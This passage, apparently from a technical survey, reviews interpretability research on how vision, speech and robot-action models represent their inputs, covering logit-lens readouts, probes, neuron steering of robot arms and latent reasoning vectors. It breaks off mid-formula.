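Deleting the image after about 200 tokens lowered most of the models' scores only slightly. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was an exception on logic puzzles, where it still scored four points below normal when the image was deleted after 300 tokens.

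The late deletions are a weaker test because many answers had already ended by then, especially on the illusions benchmark. On that benchmark, the deletion after 50 tokens is more informative, since it affected many more answers and still did not reduce performance.

Removing the image tokens may not remove all the visual information, because the vectors at earlier text positions stay in memory and may contain details from the picture that the model never wrote down. The experiment therefore shows when the model can do without the original patches, but not that its written words contain everything it took from them.

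### Shared content, separate routes

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests why multimodal models answer questions about some visual content much better than others. The models did much better on visual tasks involving things with names, although probes found enough information for the tasks in the internal vectors either way. Teaching the models arbitrary names for unfamiliar shapes removed much of the difference. A model can then match two shapes by comparing their names instead of their visual details. This fits the results of Fu and colleagues, whose models' performance dropped most on matching points in two views of a scene, where the points often have no names.

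Pictures and text can thus lead to shared content through different steps. The swaps by Nikankin and colleagues and the task vectors both locate this shared content mainly at text positions, after the model has processed the picture. How well a model can use a picture then depends on whether the content reaches those positions in a usable form and early enough. In the LLaVA models it often arrives too late for recalling facts, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B seem to avoid most of that delay.

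A researcher who has found the components a model uses to count words in a list cannot assume that the same components count objects in a picture, even when the model gives the same number for both. Disabling them might stop the model from counting words but not objects.

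## Speech and sound

A transcript of someone saying "She didn't take the money" preserves the five words but omits the speaker's voice, accent and mood, the noise in the room, and the stress that tells a listener whether somebody else took the money or she took something else. Speech, unlike a photograph, has a transcript, so researchers can test whether a model turns the input into words and, separately, examine what happens to everything the words leave out.

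A transcript leaves out the speaker's emphasis, and models can predict only some of it from text. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) had models predict whether the reader of an audiobook gave each word no emphasis, some or a lot. Always choosing a word's most common label was right 62.0 per cent of the time, and the best text model reached 68.8 per cent. A classifier that used the encoder of Whisper, a speech recogniser, reached 84.7 per cent. The labels for two people who read the same passage matched only 63.8 per cent of the time. Much of the emphasis therefore depends on the reader and can be learned only from the audio.

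### Spoken words in the middle layers

Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied models that take in and produce speech as discrete codes. A separate network assigns each short slice of sound to one of 500 codes, and the language model's vocabulary includes these codes as well as text tokens. The training data mixes pure speech, pure text and interleaved sequences, which switch between the two within a sentence. For example, the text "the monkey climbed" may continue with the speech codes for "the tall" and then the text "tree". The model is trained only to predict the next token. Each word appears as either speech or text, so the training data never pairs a recording with its transcript.

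The logit lens can return either speech codes or text here. In the main model, built on Llama 3.2 3B, speech codes dominated at speech positions in layers 0 to 2, text tokens in layers 3 to 25, and speech codes again in layers 26 to 28. For text input, text tokens dominated in every layer.

This pattern is weak evidence by itself. Llama 3.2 has about 128,000 text tokens, so a lens that returned noise would also give more than 99 per cent of the probability to text. Sternberg and her co-authors repeated the measurement with only the 200 most probable tokens, but 200 tokens picked at random would be almost all text too.

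It is more telling whether the right word appears. The researchers counted a word as recovered if its first text token ranked among the top k at any speech position within the word and at any layer:

recall@k = share of words w for which some position in w, at some layer, has w in its top k

The researchers tested 282 short prompts in a synthetic voice, such as "The capital of France is". With k = 10, the logit lens recovered about 62 per cent of the words, LatentLens (which looks for similar vectors from real text) 69 per cent, and a linear probe over 80 per cent. For other words of similar frequency, the rate was only about 15 per cent with LatentLens and 9 per cent with the probe. On 2,100 natural recordings, the logit lens recovered 72 per cent of the words, LatentLens 40 per cent and the probe 89 per cent.

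Each word has many chances to be recovered, because a typical word covers six speech positions and the model has 28 layers. When the researchers looked only at a word's last position, the logit lens recovered 34 per cent of words. When they accepted only the top-ranked token, it recovered 37 per cent. The comparison words had just as many chances, so the effect is real. But in 82 per cent of the cases where a layer contained the right word, the word appeared at no more than two positions.

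Words often form gradually as the sound arrives. The lens returned "king" before "kingdom" and "pack" before "Pakistan", and it settled on "line" when the spoken word was "lime". Such errors suggest that the readout follows the sound and is not only a guess from context. The model also predicts upcoming words as text. The next word was among the lens's top ten in 24 per cent of cases, and at the end of a prompt the answer was among them in 42 per cent, as with "London" after "The capital of the United Kingdom is".

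Sternberg and colleagues did not test whether the models use these words. Models with higher recovery more often gave a true spoken fact a higher probability than a false one (rank correlation 0.70), but better training could improve both recovery and the ability to tell true facts from false ones.

### Which training produces the effect

To find out where the hidden transcription comes from, the researchers trained variants of the same model and compared them with the published one, using the logit lens:

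| Starting weights | Training data | Spoken words recovered (top ten) |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | One-third interleaved (published model) | 61.9% |
| Text model | One-third interleaved (new run) | 48.8% |
| Text model | Two-thirds interleaved | 49.1% |
| Text model | Five-sixths interleaved | 2.7% |
| Text model | Speech and text, not interleaved | 3.8% |
| Text model | Speech only | 0.2% |
| Random | Speech and text, not interleaved | 5.8% |
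| Random | One-third interleaved | 2.2% |

Interleaving speech and text probably matters because the model has to identify the spoken words to predict the text that follows. A pretrained text model already has useful vectors for those words, so the easiest solution is to turn speech into similar vectors. Chameleon's image codes also share a vocabulary with text, but no single word could replace an image code in a sentence.

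The runs from random weights are less conclusive because they lasted only 20,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens, which is very little for training a language model from scratch. Interleaving was not enough at this scale, but longer training might change the result.

It is unclear why recovery fell from 49 per cent in the two-thirds run to 3 per cent in the five-sixths run, which had the most interleaving. Sternberg and colleagues tentatively suggest that so much interleaving may shift the training distribution or leave the model too little pure speech and text. However, the share of pure sequences only halved between these runs, from a third to a sixth. Even within the top 30, the five-sixths model recovered only 17 per cent, against 65 per cent for the two-thirds model, so the right words were not just ranked a few places lower. A failed training run also seems unlikely, because the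 interleaved models that started from a text model did better on standard speech tests than the others, as expected.

The comparison used only the logit lens, so the five-sixths model may still represent the spoken words in directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't pick up. LatentLens or a probe could test for this. The result could also be due to chance, since each mixture had only one run, although the two models with one-third interleaving differed by only 13 points. On present evidence, the effect needs both text pretraining and interleaved data, but having both doesn't guarantee it.

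### Changing the sound and keeping the text

In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-Omni, which receives continuous vectors from an audio encoder. They gave the model an audio clip followed by a question with four options. They then applied the logit lens at the audio positions and found the best rank that each option's first token reached in a given band of layers. They took the option with the best rank as the lens's answer.

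Some words rank higher than others whatever the model hears. The researchers therefore kept the question and options identical and replaced the clip with another of the same category, or with silence. On 140 clips, the lens's answer was right this often (chance is 25 per cent):

| Layers | Real clip | Different clip | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.0% | 31.8% | 38.0% |
| Middle | 40.0% | 32.2% | 21.8% |
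| Late | 48.9% | 26.3% | 34.7% |

The real clip scored higher than the different clip in every band, so the readout depends on the sound. Fan, Li and colleagues also conclude that this content stands out most clearly in the middle layers, as in the workspace that Gurnee and colleagues described for text. But they base this on the comparison with silence, which is uneven because silent clips had fewer audio positions and so fewer chances of a good rank. The different clips had nearly as many positions as the real ones. The real sound's advantage over them was smallest in the middle layers, at 7.8 points, compared with 9.2 in the early layers and 22.6 in the late ones.

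"Readable" is also generous, since the median rank of the right answer with the real clip was 2,297th out of 152,064 tokens. At that rank, the answer can be picked from four options more often than chance, but someone who read only the top ten tokens would usually miss it.

The study's most striking example is a clip with a question about which president had to resign. When asked for a transcript, the model produced only a garbled fragment, and its free description mentioned a president and politicians in general. Yet the lens ranked "water" and "gate" first at neighbouring audio positions, along with "scandal", "president" and "Nixon". Fan, Li and colleagues interpret this as a hidden chain of inference. But if the speaker said "Watergate", implicit transcription would also produce "water" followed by "gate", and the speaker could have said it even though the model didn't write it down.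 The researchers acknowledge this possibility. In a similar clip about Kennedy, they don't count "assassination" as an inference, because the model had partly transcribed it.

Many of the readouts were not in English, although the clips and questions were. Over 948 clips, 38.5 per cent of the top-ranked real words at audio positions were Chinese and 52.6 per cent were English. A general preference for common Chinese tokens does not fully explain this, because the Chinese word for music ranked first at one or more positions in 30 per cent of music clips but only 6 per cent of the others. A transcript of English speech would not contain that word, so at least some of the content is represented in a form not tied to the words spoken.

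To test what sound adds to words, the researchers gave the model either a clip or a caption that the model had written for it under instructions to leave out emotion. With a recording of a roar, "lion" was readable across the middle layers and the model answered correctly, but with the caption it answered "wolf". In a small comparison of 27 clips where the two versions led to different results, the speaker's role was readable in 24 (88.9 per cent) with audio and 19 (70.4 per cent) with the caption. On a larger set of 1,000 clips, accuracy was 7.6 points higher with audio than with captions. For spoken trivia questions, where the voice adds nothing useful, the model did at least as well with text.

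The patching test used ten clips that the model answered correctly only with the sound. The researchers ran the model without the sound and restored the original vectors at the audio positions in one band of layers. Restoring them in the early band corrected all ten answers, in the middle band nine, and in the late band none. By the late layers, the needed information has evidently already moved to other positions, much as it does with images. Because the test replaces whole vectors, it shows that the model uses the audio positions, but not that it uses the part of the vectors that the lens turns into words.

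The swap gave a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model from the same family. Nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds more widely. The seven detailed examples are hand-picked, and only 4 to 30 per cent of the audio positions in a clip carried the relevant concept. The best rank over all positions does not show this sparsity.

### Voice, emotion and other sounds

In the models with interleaved training, the correct spoken word ranks first in an open vocabulary at the position of the sound, before anyone asks for it. This is a demanding standard, and Qwen3-Omni's "lion" comes close to it in a few clips. For voice and emotion, the evidence mostly shows that content is nameable, meaning that the model can label it when asked.

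Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *AudioLens*, studied how audio models identify a speaker's gender, language and emotion, and the animal that made a sound. They ended each prompt with words such as "The speaker's gender is" and applied the logit lens at "is", the last word before the model's answer. To count as correct, the right label only had to rank above the other listed labels. Qwen2-Audio, one of three models in the study, had an accuracy of 86 per cent for gender, 90 for language, 64 for emotion and 89 for animals.

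When the model got the answer wrong, the right label had often ranked first in some middle layer before falling behind. The early lead is more informative than the fall, which is partly a result of selecting wrong answers, where the right label cannot rank first at the end. In the model DeSTA2, adding the vector from such a layer back in five layers later raised accuracy on animals by a relative 16 per cent.

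Yang and colleagues also stopped the last position from attending to the audio. Accuracy usually dropped, even though the preceding word, such as "gender", could still attend to the audio. So the models seem to retrieve these attributes from the audio positions when they predict the label, instead of storing a verbal description of the speaker beforehand.

Probes often recover more than the models report. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) studied Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, which uses Whisper's encoder. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered, and probed the language-model layers:

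| Property | Model | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | Qwen2-Audio | 94.6% (encoder) | 87.8% |
| Speaking style | Qwen2-Audio | 78–80% | 19.7% |
| Speaking style | Qwen2.5-Omni | 74–81% | 53.7% |

Random guessing among the seven speaking styles would be correct 14.3 per cent of the time. Qwen2-Audio mostly classified tone by the words, and labelled "Go to hell!" angry or disgusted in six of the seven styles. Qwen2.5-Omni recognised whispering 94 per cent of the time, against 1 per cent for Qwen2-Audio. Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen2.5-Omni's training to produce speech, for which information about style is useful. This is plausible, but the two models also have different connectors.

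Part of the gap in accuracy between the probe and the model's answers comes from vocabulary. The probe learned the seven labels from examples, while the model had to describe the tone in its own words and was marked correct only if it used a matching keyword. Qwen2.5-Omni called one sad reading of a weather forecast "sleepy", which was marked wrong although it fits a slow, quiet voice. All the recordings came from four speakers.

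The logit lens can also find the right label when the model does not output it. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, used recordings with matched wording that differed in emotion, or in whether the speaker asked a question or made a statement. They had eleven usable model-dataset combinations across four models. In eight, the logit lens at the answer position separated the categories well in a late layer. In seven of those eight, the models' answers reflected the distinction only partially, compared with their answers when the text stated the tone. One model, DeSTA2.5-Audio, labeled every recording a statement, although a linear classifier could perfectly separate questions from statements using the model's internal vectors.

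Adding the average difference between the two categories to that late vector always shifted the answer in the expected direction. Strong versions of this edit also turned some statements into questions, so the edit partly works by pushing the model towards a word. The result shows that the model could have given the right label, but doesn't explain why it normally doesn't.

Speech recognisers can also encode information that their output doesn't reflect. Whisper sometimes transcribes noise as fluent sentences, yet Glazer and colleagues could distinguish such clips from real speech without error by probing its decoder. In *AudioSAE* (2026), Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Whisper's encoder and found features for laughter, whispering and background noises. By adjusting features, they cut Whisper's false detections of speech by 70 per cent.

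The encoder can also favour words that fit the context. When a synthetic voice said "white lice" where the context suggested "white rice", Whisper sometimes wrote "rice". In 85 per cent of such errors, Glazer and colleagues could restore the spoken word by disrupting some component of the encoder with activations from white noise. They searched over many components, so this figure is a best case. Still, when a lens finds words early in an adapter-based audio model, the encoder may already have partly identified them.

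### Sound that no lens names

To show that a model uses sound content it has no word for, researchers would have to find the content with a probe, fail to find it with a good lens, and then change the model's answer by altering the content. None of these studies does all three, but several provide part of the evidence.

Pitch is a good candidate, because it varies continuously and few of its values have names. Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, probed Gemma 4 12B, whose language-model layers do all the audio processing. At layer 4, a linear probe explained 93 per cent of the variation in pitch between voiced slices of sound. This fell to 46 per cent halfway through the 48 layers and 24 per cent at the end. Individual speech sounds were easiest to identify at layer 11. Information about who was speaking declined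 sharply in the deeper layers, while the speaker's gender stayed more accessible. Rahul and colleagues did not apply a lens or test whether the model uses any of this information.

*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, probes for properties of the speaker were most reliable in the first seven layers. Vocabulary lenses work worst in these layers, so an empty readout there is weak evidence that the model has not represented those properties.

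*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features in a speech model, then tested how well automatically written labels predict when each feature is active. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the labels averaged 0.92 for text features and 0.65 for audio features. Some audio features had clear descriptions, such as breaths, stuttering or laughter. The low audio average may mean that many others follow sound patterns that are hard to put into words, or only that the labelling method suits text better.

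An empty readout can also mean that the content is missing. People tend to agree on which invented words sound round and which sound pointed. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Like Humans?*, found that Qwen3-Omni's ratings of 536 spoken pseudowords correlated with human ratings at only 0.47, when the reliability of the human ratings would allow a correlation of up to 0.84. In the logit lens, the model's ratings barely differed at any layer between words that people hear as round and words they hear as pointed, but its ratings of round and pointed shapes differed clearly in the late layers. The word ratings also hardly reflected spectral tilt, the balance between low and high frequencies, which best predicts human judgements. Without a probe for spectral tilt, we can't tell whether the model has lost this information or fails to use it.

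Peng and Nuchged provide the closest example of unnamed content that affects an answer. They trained sparse autoencoders on the late layer where the lens worked best and selected the features that most influenced the answer. Changing fewer than about 100 features was enough to make the models answer "question". In three of the four models, the leading features correlated most strongly with the slope of the pitch, the textbook cue for a question, but the correlation was only about 0.3. The features still separated questions from statements clearly, so they must respond to a more complex pattern in the sound than the slope alone, one the researchers have no name for.

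## Robot actions

The audio models above mostly output text, whereas a vision-language-action model given an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" outputs small displacements for a robot arm. Most of these models start from a pretrained vision-language model. Training then scores only the movements, so the model's word-like representations remain useful only where they help move the arm.

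### From a displacement to a token

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2 and trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. Each of its movements has seven parts, which *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) lists as three displacements of the gripper, three rotations and the gripper's state. For each part, the developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. Llama's tokenizer had only 100 spare entries, so they overwrote the last 256 items of its vocabulary, which are used least in text.

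Suppose the range for forward displacements is −20 to 20 millimetres, and the gripper should move forward by 6. Rescaling to between −1 and 1 gives

x′ = 2 × (6 + 20) / (20 + 20) − 1 = 0.3

and the bin is the whole part of

256 × (x′ + 1) / 2 = 166.4

or 166. Llama 2 has 32,000 vocabulary items, numbered from 0, so the last 256 begin at 31,744. If the bins follow in order, bin 166 becomes token 31,744 + 166 = 31,910. To carry out the movement, the software turns the token back into the middle of its bin, 6.02 millimetres. Six more tokens supply the other parts.

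At seven tokens per movement, a sequence of 50 movements takes 350 tokens. A method called FAST needs fewer. As *SA-VLA* (2026) explains, it converts the sequence into frequencies and then merges common combinations into single tokens, much as text tokenizers merge letters into word pieces. The model π0-FAST uses these compressed tokens.

### Movement without a vocabulary

The original π0 (pi-zero) and its successor π0.5 have no action tokens at the output. A smaller transformer, the action expert, draws on the language model's internal vectors and produces continuous numbers. It learns by flow matching, which Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, set out as follows. Training mixes a demonstrated action x₁ with random noise x₀:

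x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, with t between 0 and 1

and the expert learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action:

loss = ‖v(x_t, t, o) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

where v is its prediction and o is what the language model supplies. If the noise is −4 and the demonstrated displacement is 6, the right prediction is 10. In use, π0.5 starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps, each a tenth of the predicted distance. With perfect predictions it would go from −4 to −3, then to −2, and arrive at 6.

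Discrete tokens are slower to generate, but according to *ActionCodec* (2026) they better preserve the language model's knowledge and ability to follow instructions. Some models with continuous output therefore also train on discrete tokens as a side task. Other robots generate readable text before they move. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) lists eight kinds of output that can guide a robot, including written plans and program code.

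### What a vocabulary lens returns

If a researcher applies the logit lens when OpenVLA is about to output token 31,910, the top item will carry its old label, a rarely used piece of text unrelated to moving forward. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) replaced these labels with bin values in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, where one such item appears as "action: 0.428". But the same 256 items serve all seven parts of a movement, so token 31,910 means 6 millimetres forward for one part and a rotation or a gripper setting for another. With FAST, an item stands for a piece of a compressed pattern and has no single displacement.

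An action expert has no vocabulary for a lens to rank, because its last step turns a vector into motor values. The language model's unembedding matrix is not a substitute. In SmolVLA, a small model with an action expert, the expert's vectors have 480 numbers and the language model's have 960, so the matrix can't be multiplied with the expert's vectors. Even when the lengths match, nothing in training makes the coordinates match. A lens can still describe the language model's vectors, and therefore some of the information that reaches the expert, but it can't show how the expert uses that information.

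### Words that survive in the weights

Häon and colleagues applied a vocabulary lens to the model's weights instead of its internal states. The output of the MLP in each layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢ is its value vector. The neuron adds wᵢ, scaled by fᵢ(x), to the residual stream. Multiplying wᵢ by the unembedding matrix shows which vocabulary items the neuron promotes, whatever the input.

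The researchers randomly sampled ten value vectors from each layer of PaliGemma, a vision-language model, and of π0, a robot model built on it. They looked for vectors with at least 4 related items among their top 30, and separated items related in meaning from those only spelled alike. Meaningful patterns were about as common after robot training as before. One value vector in the robot model promoted "tough", "strength" and "strong". Another, in the last layer, promoted Spanish given names such as "javier" and "jorge".

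A robot doesn't need first names to move bowls, so the first-name vector probably survived because changing it would not have improved the robot's performance in training. The same may be true of many other vectors. If most value vectors were left over from before training, we would expect similar rates before and after it, whether or not the robot uses them.

Training added action tokens at every layer of both OpenVLA and π0. They made up at least a few per cent of the value vectors' top 100 items at each layer, and most of them at the last. Häon and colleagues conclude that the models don't reason about the task first and then switch to control. When they compared π0-FAST with a version fine-tuned on another robot dataset, nearly all the largest changes were in action tokens. Common words from the dataset's instructions also became about 20% more frequent.

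Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, also labelled neurons by the words associated with them. In the language model of π0.5, the share associated with motion verbs rose from 26 per cent in the first layer to 40 per cent in the last, while the share for objects fell from 22 to 18 per cent. But the five categories, all to do with robot tasks, cover 97 per cent of the last layer's neurons, which leaves only 3 per cent for everything else, such as given names. The method probably gave nearly every neuron its closest category, so these shares are weak evidence of what the neurons represent.

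### Steering with "slow" and "low"

To see whether the surviving words can affect movement, Häon and colleagues chose sets of neurons by their top items and fixed their activations at a constant value. They tested OpenVLA on ten long tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. The gripper moved 27.7 per cent farther on average when they fixed "fast" neurons than when they fixed "slow" ones. The effect varied with the settings, from slightly negative to large (standardised differences of −0.09 to 1.42). Fixing "up" neurons had almost no effect when they came only from the first half of the layers, and nearly the full effect when they came only from the second half.

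The tests on a real arm used π0-FAST. The researchers fine-tuned it on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket along low, medium or high paths, all with the same instruction. A second version learned to put a toy seal on a plate at three speeds, from instructions that didn't mention speed. The researchers then held the activations of six neurons at a time fixed.

Editing the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and editing the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. Both edits had more effect than adding the word "low" or "slow" to the instruction. Editing the "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the model's normal path was already high and fast. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unedited movements, while the researchers recorded what the edited model would have done.

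Both successes were reductions, which a general damping of movement would also produce. Changing six random neurons had little effect, which is evidence against that explanation, but only one random set was tested. The neurons can also affect movement more directly. One of the six "slow" neurons had four action codes among its top ten items, so fixing it at a high value raises the scores of those codes as well as the word. Robot training may have linked slow movements to a neuron that already represented "slow", which would be a real connection between word and action. Repeating the test with only neurons that promote no action codes would show how much the words contribute.

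### Recombining instructions

In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) worked with whole instructions instead of single words. Li ran π0 on 20 demonstrations of a task and averaged its internal vectors across them, separately for each layer and each position in the instruction. With a blank instruction, π0 succeeded in 16 to 28 per cent of attempts on three groups of LIBERO tasks. Adding the averaged vectors back raised the success rate to 81 to 94 per cent.

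Li then built 20 new tasks from parts of old ones. The model had learned to put the cream cheese in the bowl and to put the bowl on the cabinet, but not to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. If T₁ and T₂ are the averaged vectors for the two old tasks, the edit simplifies to

new h = h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

where α rises from 0 to 1 during the task. The edit pushes towards the first task at the start and towards the second by the end. Success on the new tasks rose from 9 to 83 per cent.

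Much of this gain doesn't require access to the model's internal vectors. When Li switched from the first written instruction to the second halfway through, π0 succeeded 69 per cent of the time. The model evidently had both skills but lacked a way to put them in order.

The averaged vectors are hard to read as words. Li matched them to the nearest word embeddings, as the embedding lens does. For an instruction to move a black bowl from the stove to a plate, the matches from the third layer included "black" and "stove" among rare symbols and programming terms such as "QSize". Yet the resulting strings often worked as instructions. Strings from the third layer led to success in 56 and 68 per cent of attempts on two of the three groups of tasks, and strings from the first layer in 66 to 98 per cent on all three.

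Even a readable object name can mislead, because a model may have learned to treat it as the name of a location. In one group of LIBERO tasks, the target is always either in the centre or at the top right. Li gave the instruction "pick up the cream cheese" for every central target and "pick up the alphabet soup" for every target at the top right, whatever the object was. Four models still succeeded 86 to 99 per cent of the time. When Li moved the targets elsewhere, all four failed every time, because the arm went to the old location and picked up whatever was there.

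### When the instruction matters

Grant and colleagues compared five models: π0.5, X-VLA, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous output. They removed the instruction in two groups of LIBERO tasks. In the first group, every task uses the same scene, so the robot can't tell from the picture what to do. In the second, the objects differ from task to task, so they give clues about what to do.

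| Model | Same scene, with instruction | Same scene, without | Different objects, with instruction | Different objects, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.6% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 12.0% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| X-VLA | 94.0% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 97.0% | 0.0% | 93.0% | 70.0% |
| SmolVLA | – | – | 89.2% | 0.0% |

In models other than SmolVLA, the instruction had much less effect when the scene made the task clear. The vectors still contained information about the instruction, since probes on late layers could distinguish the kinds of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy. When π0.5 was told not to do a task, it still did it in 29 of 30 episodes.

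Grant and colleagues recorded activity in the last two layers of π0.5's action expert during one task and copied it into a run of another. The arm followed the first task's movements in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes. The researchers conclude that the expert stores movements as fixed coordinates. The result gives limited support for that conclusion, because replacing activity in the last layers of any network largely dictates its output. Here, the copy reproduced the recorded action exactly when the starting noise was also the same.

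The same problem affects their test on a real arm. They moved an object by 10 to 15 centimetres, and with the copied vectors the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. Without the copied vectors, the same model reached the object in its new position. Li's tests with moved objects are better evidence that models memorise places, because Li did not change the internal vectors. The real arm's success without the copied vectors shows that not every fine-tuned model memorises places to the same degree.

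### What averaging removes

π0.5 plans 50 movements at once, each at its own position in the action expert. Researchers often average vectors over positions before they analyse them. If three successive positions stand for "down", "close" and "up", their average is the same as for "up", "close" and "down", so the order is gone.

Grant and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to measure the damage. In one version, they rebuilt the vector at each action position separately. In the other, they averaged over positions and wrote the same rebuilt vector to every position. The table gives the resulting success rates.

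| Model | Unedited | Rebuilt separately | Rebuilt from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

In π0.5, the averaged version failed even though the autoencoder explained more than 95 per cent of the variance in its input. A description can therefore capture nearly all of the variation and still omit information the robot needs to act.

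The loss depends on how the researchers put the autoencoder's output back into the model. When they added the autoencoder's edit to the original vectors instead of replacing them, success in one OpenVLA-OFT test rose from 0 to 73 per cent, because this kept the details of each position. They did not try this on π0.5. The language side tolerates averaging less well than the action module. In X-VLA and GR00T, averaging over the instruction's positions removed most or all of the effect of the signal that selects a goal.

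The original OpenVLA was even more fragile. Inserting an autoencoder at any layer but the last reduced its success rate to zero. Grant and colleagues attribute this to the bins, since a small error can change which token the model selects, and each wrong token affects the next.

### Changed instructions

Wulff and Cangelosi looked for the instruction's influence inside the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and changed only the instruction, by substituting synonyms or more general words, reversing directions, naming objects absent from the scene, or removing the text. They then estimated how much restoring the original vectors at each layer would change the error in the predicted movement.

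Reversing a direction or leaving out the instruction had a large effect, while using a synonym or a more general word had little. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene also had little effect, and in GR00T the effect was about as small as that of a synonym. This fits the idea that a model that recognises the scene doesn't need the object's name. In GR00T, reversing a direction strongly affected the movement but barely changed the overall geometry of the internal vectors, so a small change in those vectors can have a large effect on movement.

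These results show that changing the instruction affects the predicted actions, but they don't establish that the model understands the instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration. A robot that correctly followed "right" would depart from a demonstration of "left", but so would a robot whose actions were simply disrupted by the change. The evidence for π0.5 is also weak. Most of the effects were estimated from gradients, and these estimates agreed closely with actual activation patching in GR00T (a correlation of 0.95) but not in π0.5 (0.09). For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign.

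### Whether language concepts steer the movement

The best evidence that language steers a robot's movement concerns which task it carries out. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words, then added a direction to the vectors at those positions in an early layer of π0.5's language model. The direction was the average difference between the vectors for the true instruction and those for the filler. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, versus 12 with the filler alone, 6 with a random direction and 2 with the direction for another task. Related edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT.

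In four of the five models, content from the instruction determines the movement when the scene allows more than one. That content need not resemble words. Grant and colleagues did not translate their direction into vocabulary items, and Li's similar vectors translated mostly into unreadable strings. When the scene already determines the goal, a probe can still recover the instruction, but removing it may often have little effect on the movement.

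The case for individual word concepts is weaker. The given names are almost certainly left over from pretraining. Researchers can affect the robot's movement by activating the neurons for "slow" and "low", but Häon and colleagues did not show that these neurons are active when the robot moves slowly or stays low on its own. If they are inactive then, the model has a link between word and movement that it doesn't normally use. Recording the neurons during the study's slow and fast demonstrations would be a simple way to find out.

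## Reasoning in vectors instead of words

π0.5 passes vectors from its language model to its action expert without putting them into words. Some other models pass vectors back to themselves, as steps in a chain of reasoning that they would otherwise write out. People call this hidden reasoning, but they use the same term for two other things.

Every model does some computation between receiving its input and producing the next token. When Claude worked out how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it represented "spider" as an intermediate step within a single pass through its layers. The audio concepts that became readable in Qwen3-Omni before it answered also arose within a single pass. The number of layers limits how many such steps can happen in sequence in one pass.

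A model can get past this limit by feeding its output back in as input. This output is words in written reasoning, but latent reasoning tokens are continuous vectors, which nobody can read directly.

Other models generate images as intermediate steps. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (Li, Shang et al., 2025) describes MVoT, which generates images as it reasons, and CoT-VLA, a robot model that generates an image of its next subgoal before it moves. A person can look at these images, but as with written reasoning, the model's answer may not depend on them.

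### The feedback loop

Work on latent reasoning tokens largely goes back to Coconut, a text-only method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It changes what the model receives as its next input:

written step: next input = Emb(word chosen from the scores Uh)

latent step: next input = φ(h)

Here h is the last-layer vector at the current position, U and Emb are the unembedding and embedding matrices, and φ is an optional small module that adjusts the vector. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys at most log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits. Later positions can still attend to what earlier layers computed, but only the chosen word goes back to the first layer. A latent step sends back the whole vector, which can hold many more bits.

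*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) gives the example of a man who writes 20 pages a day and wants to write three books of 400 pages each. A model that reasons in words writes "3*400=1200" and "1200/20=60" before its answer. The latent models in the study produce six vectors and then the answer, 60.

Visual versions switch between writing text and producing vectors. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) examines four of them: LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn. Each outputs a start marker and then a fixed number of vectors, typically 6 to 12. An end marker follows automatically, and the model goes back to writing text.

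### Training the vectors on pictures

To learn what these vectors should contain, the model needs targets. Most training examples therefore include a helper image, usually a part of the original picture. For the question "How many toes does the ostrich have?", the helper image might show one foot. A vision encoder turns it into vectors, and in the simplest versions averaging reduces these to the required number of targets. The model then learns to minimise

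loss = −(average log p of the next word) + γ × (average distance between ẑₖ and zₖ*)

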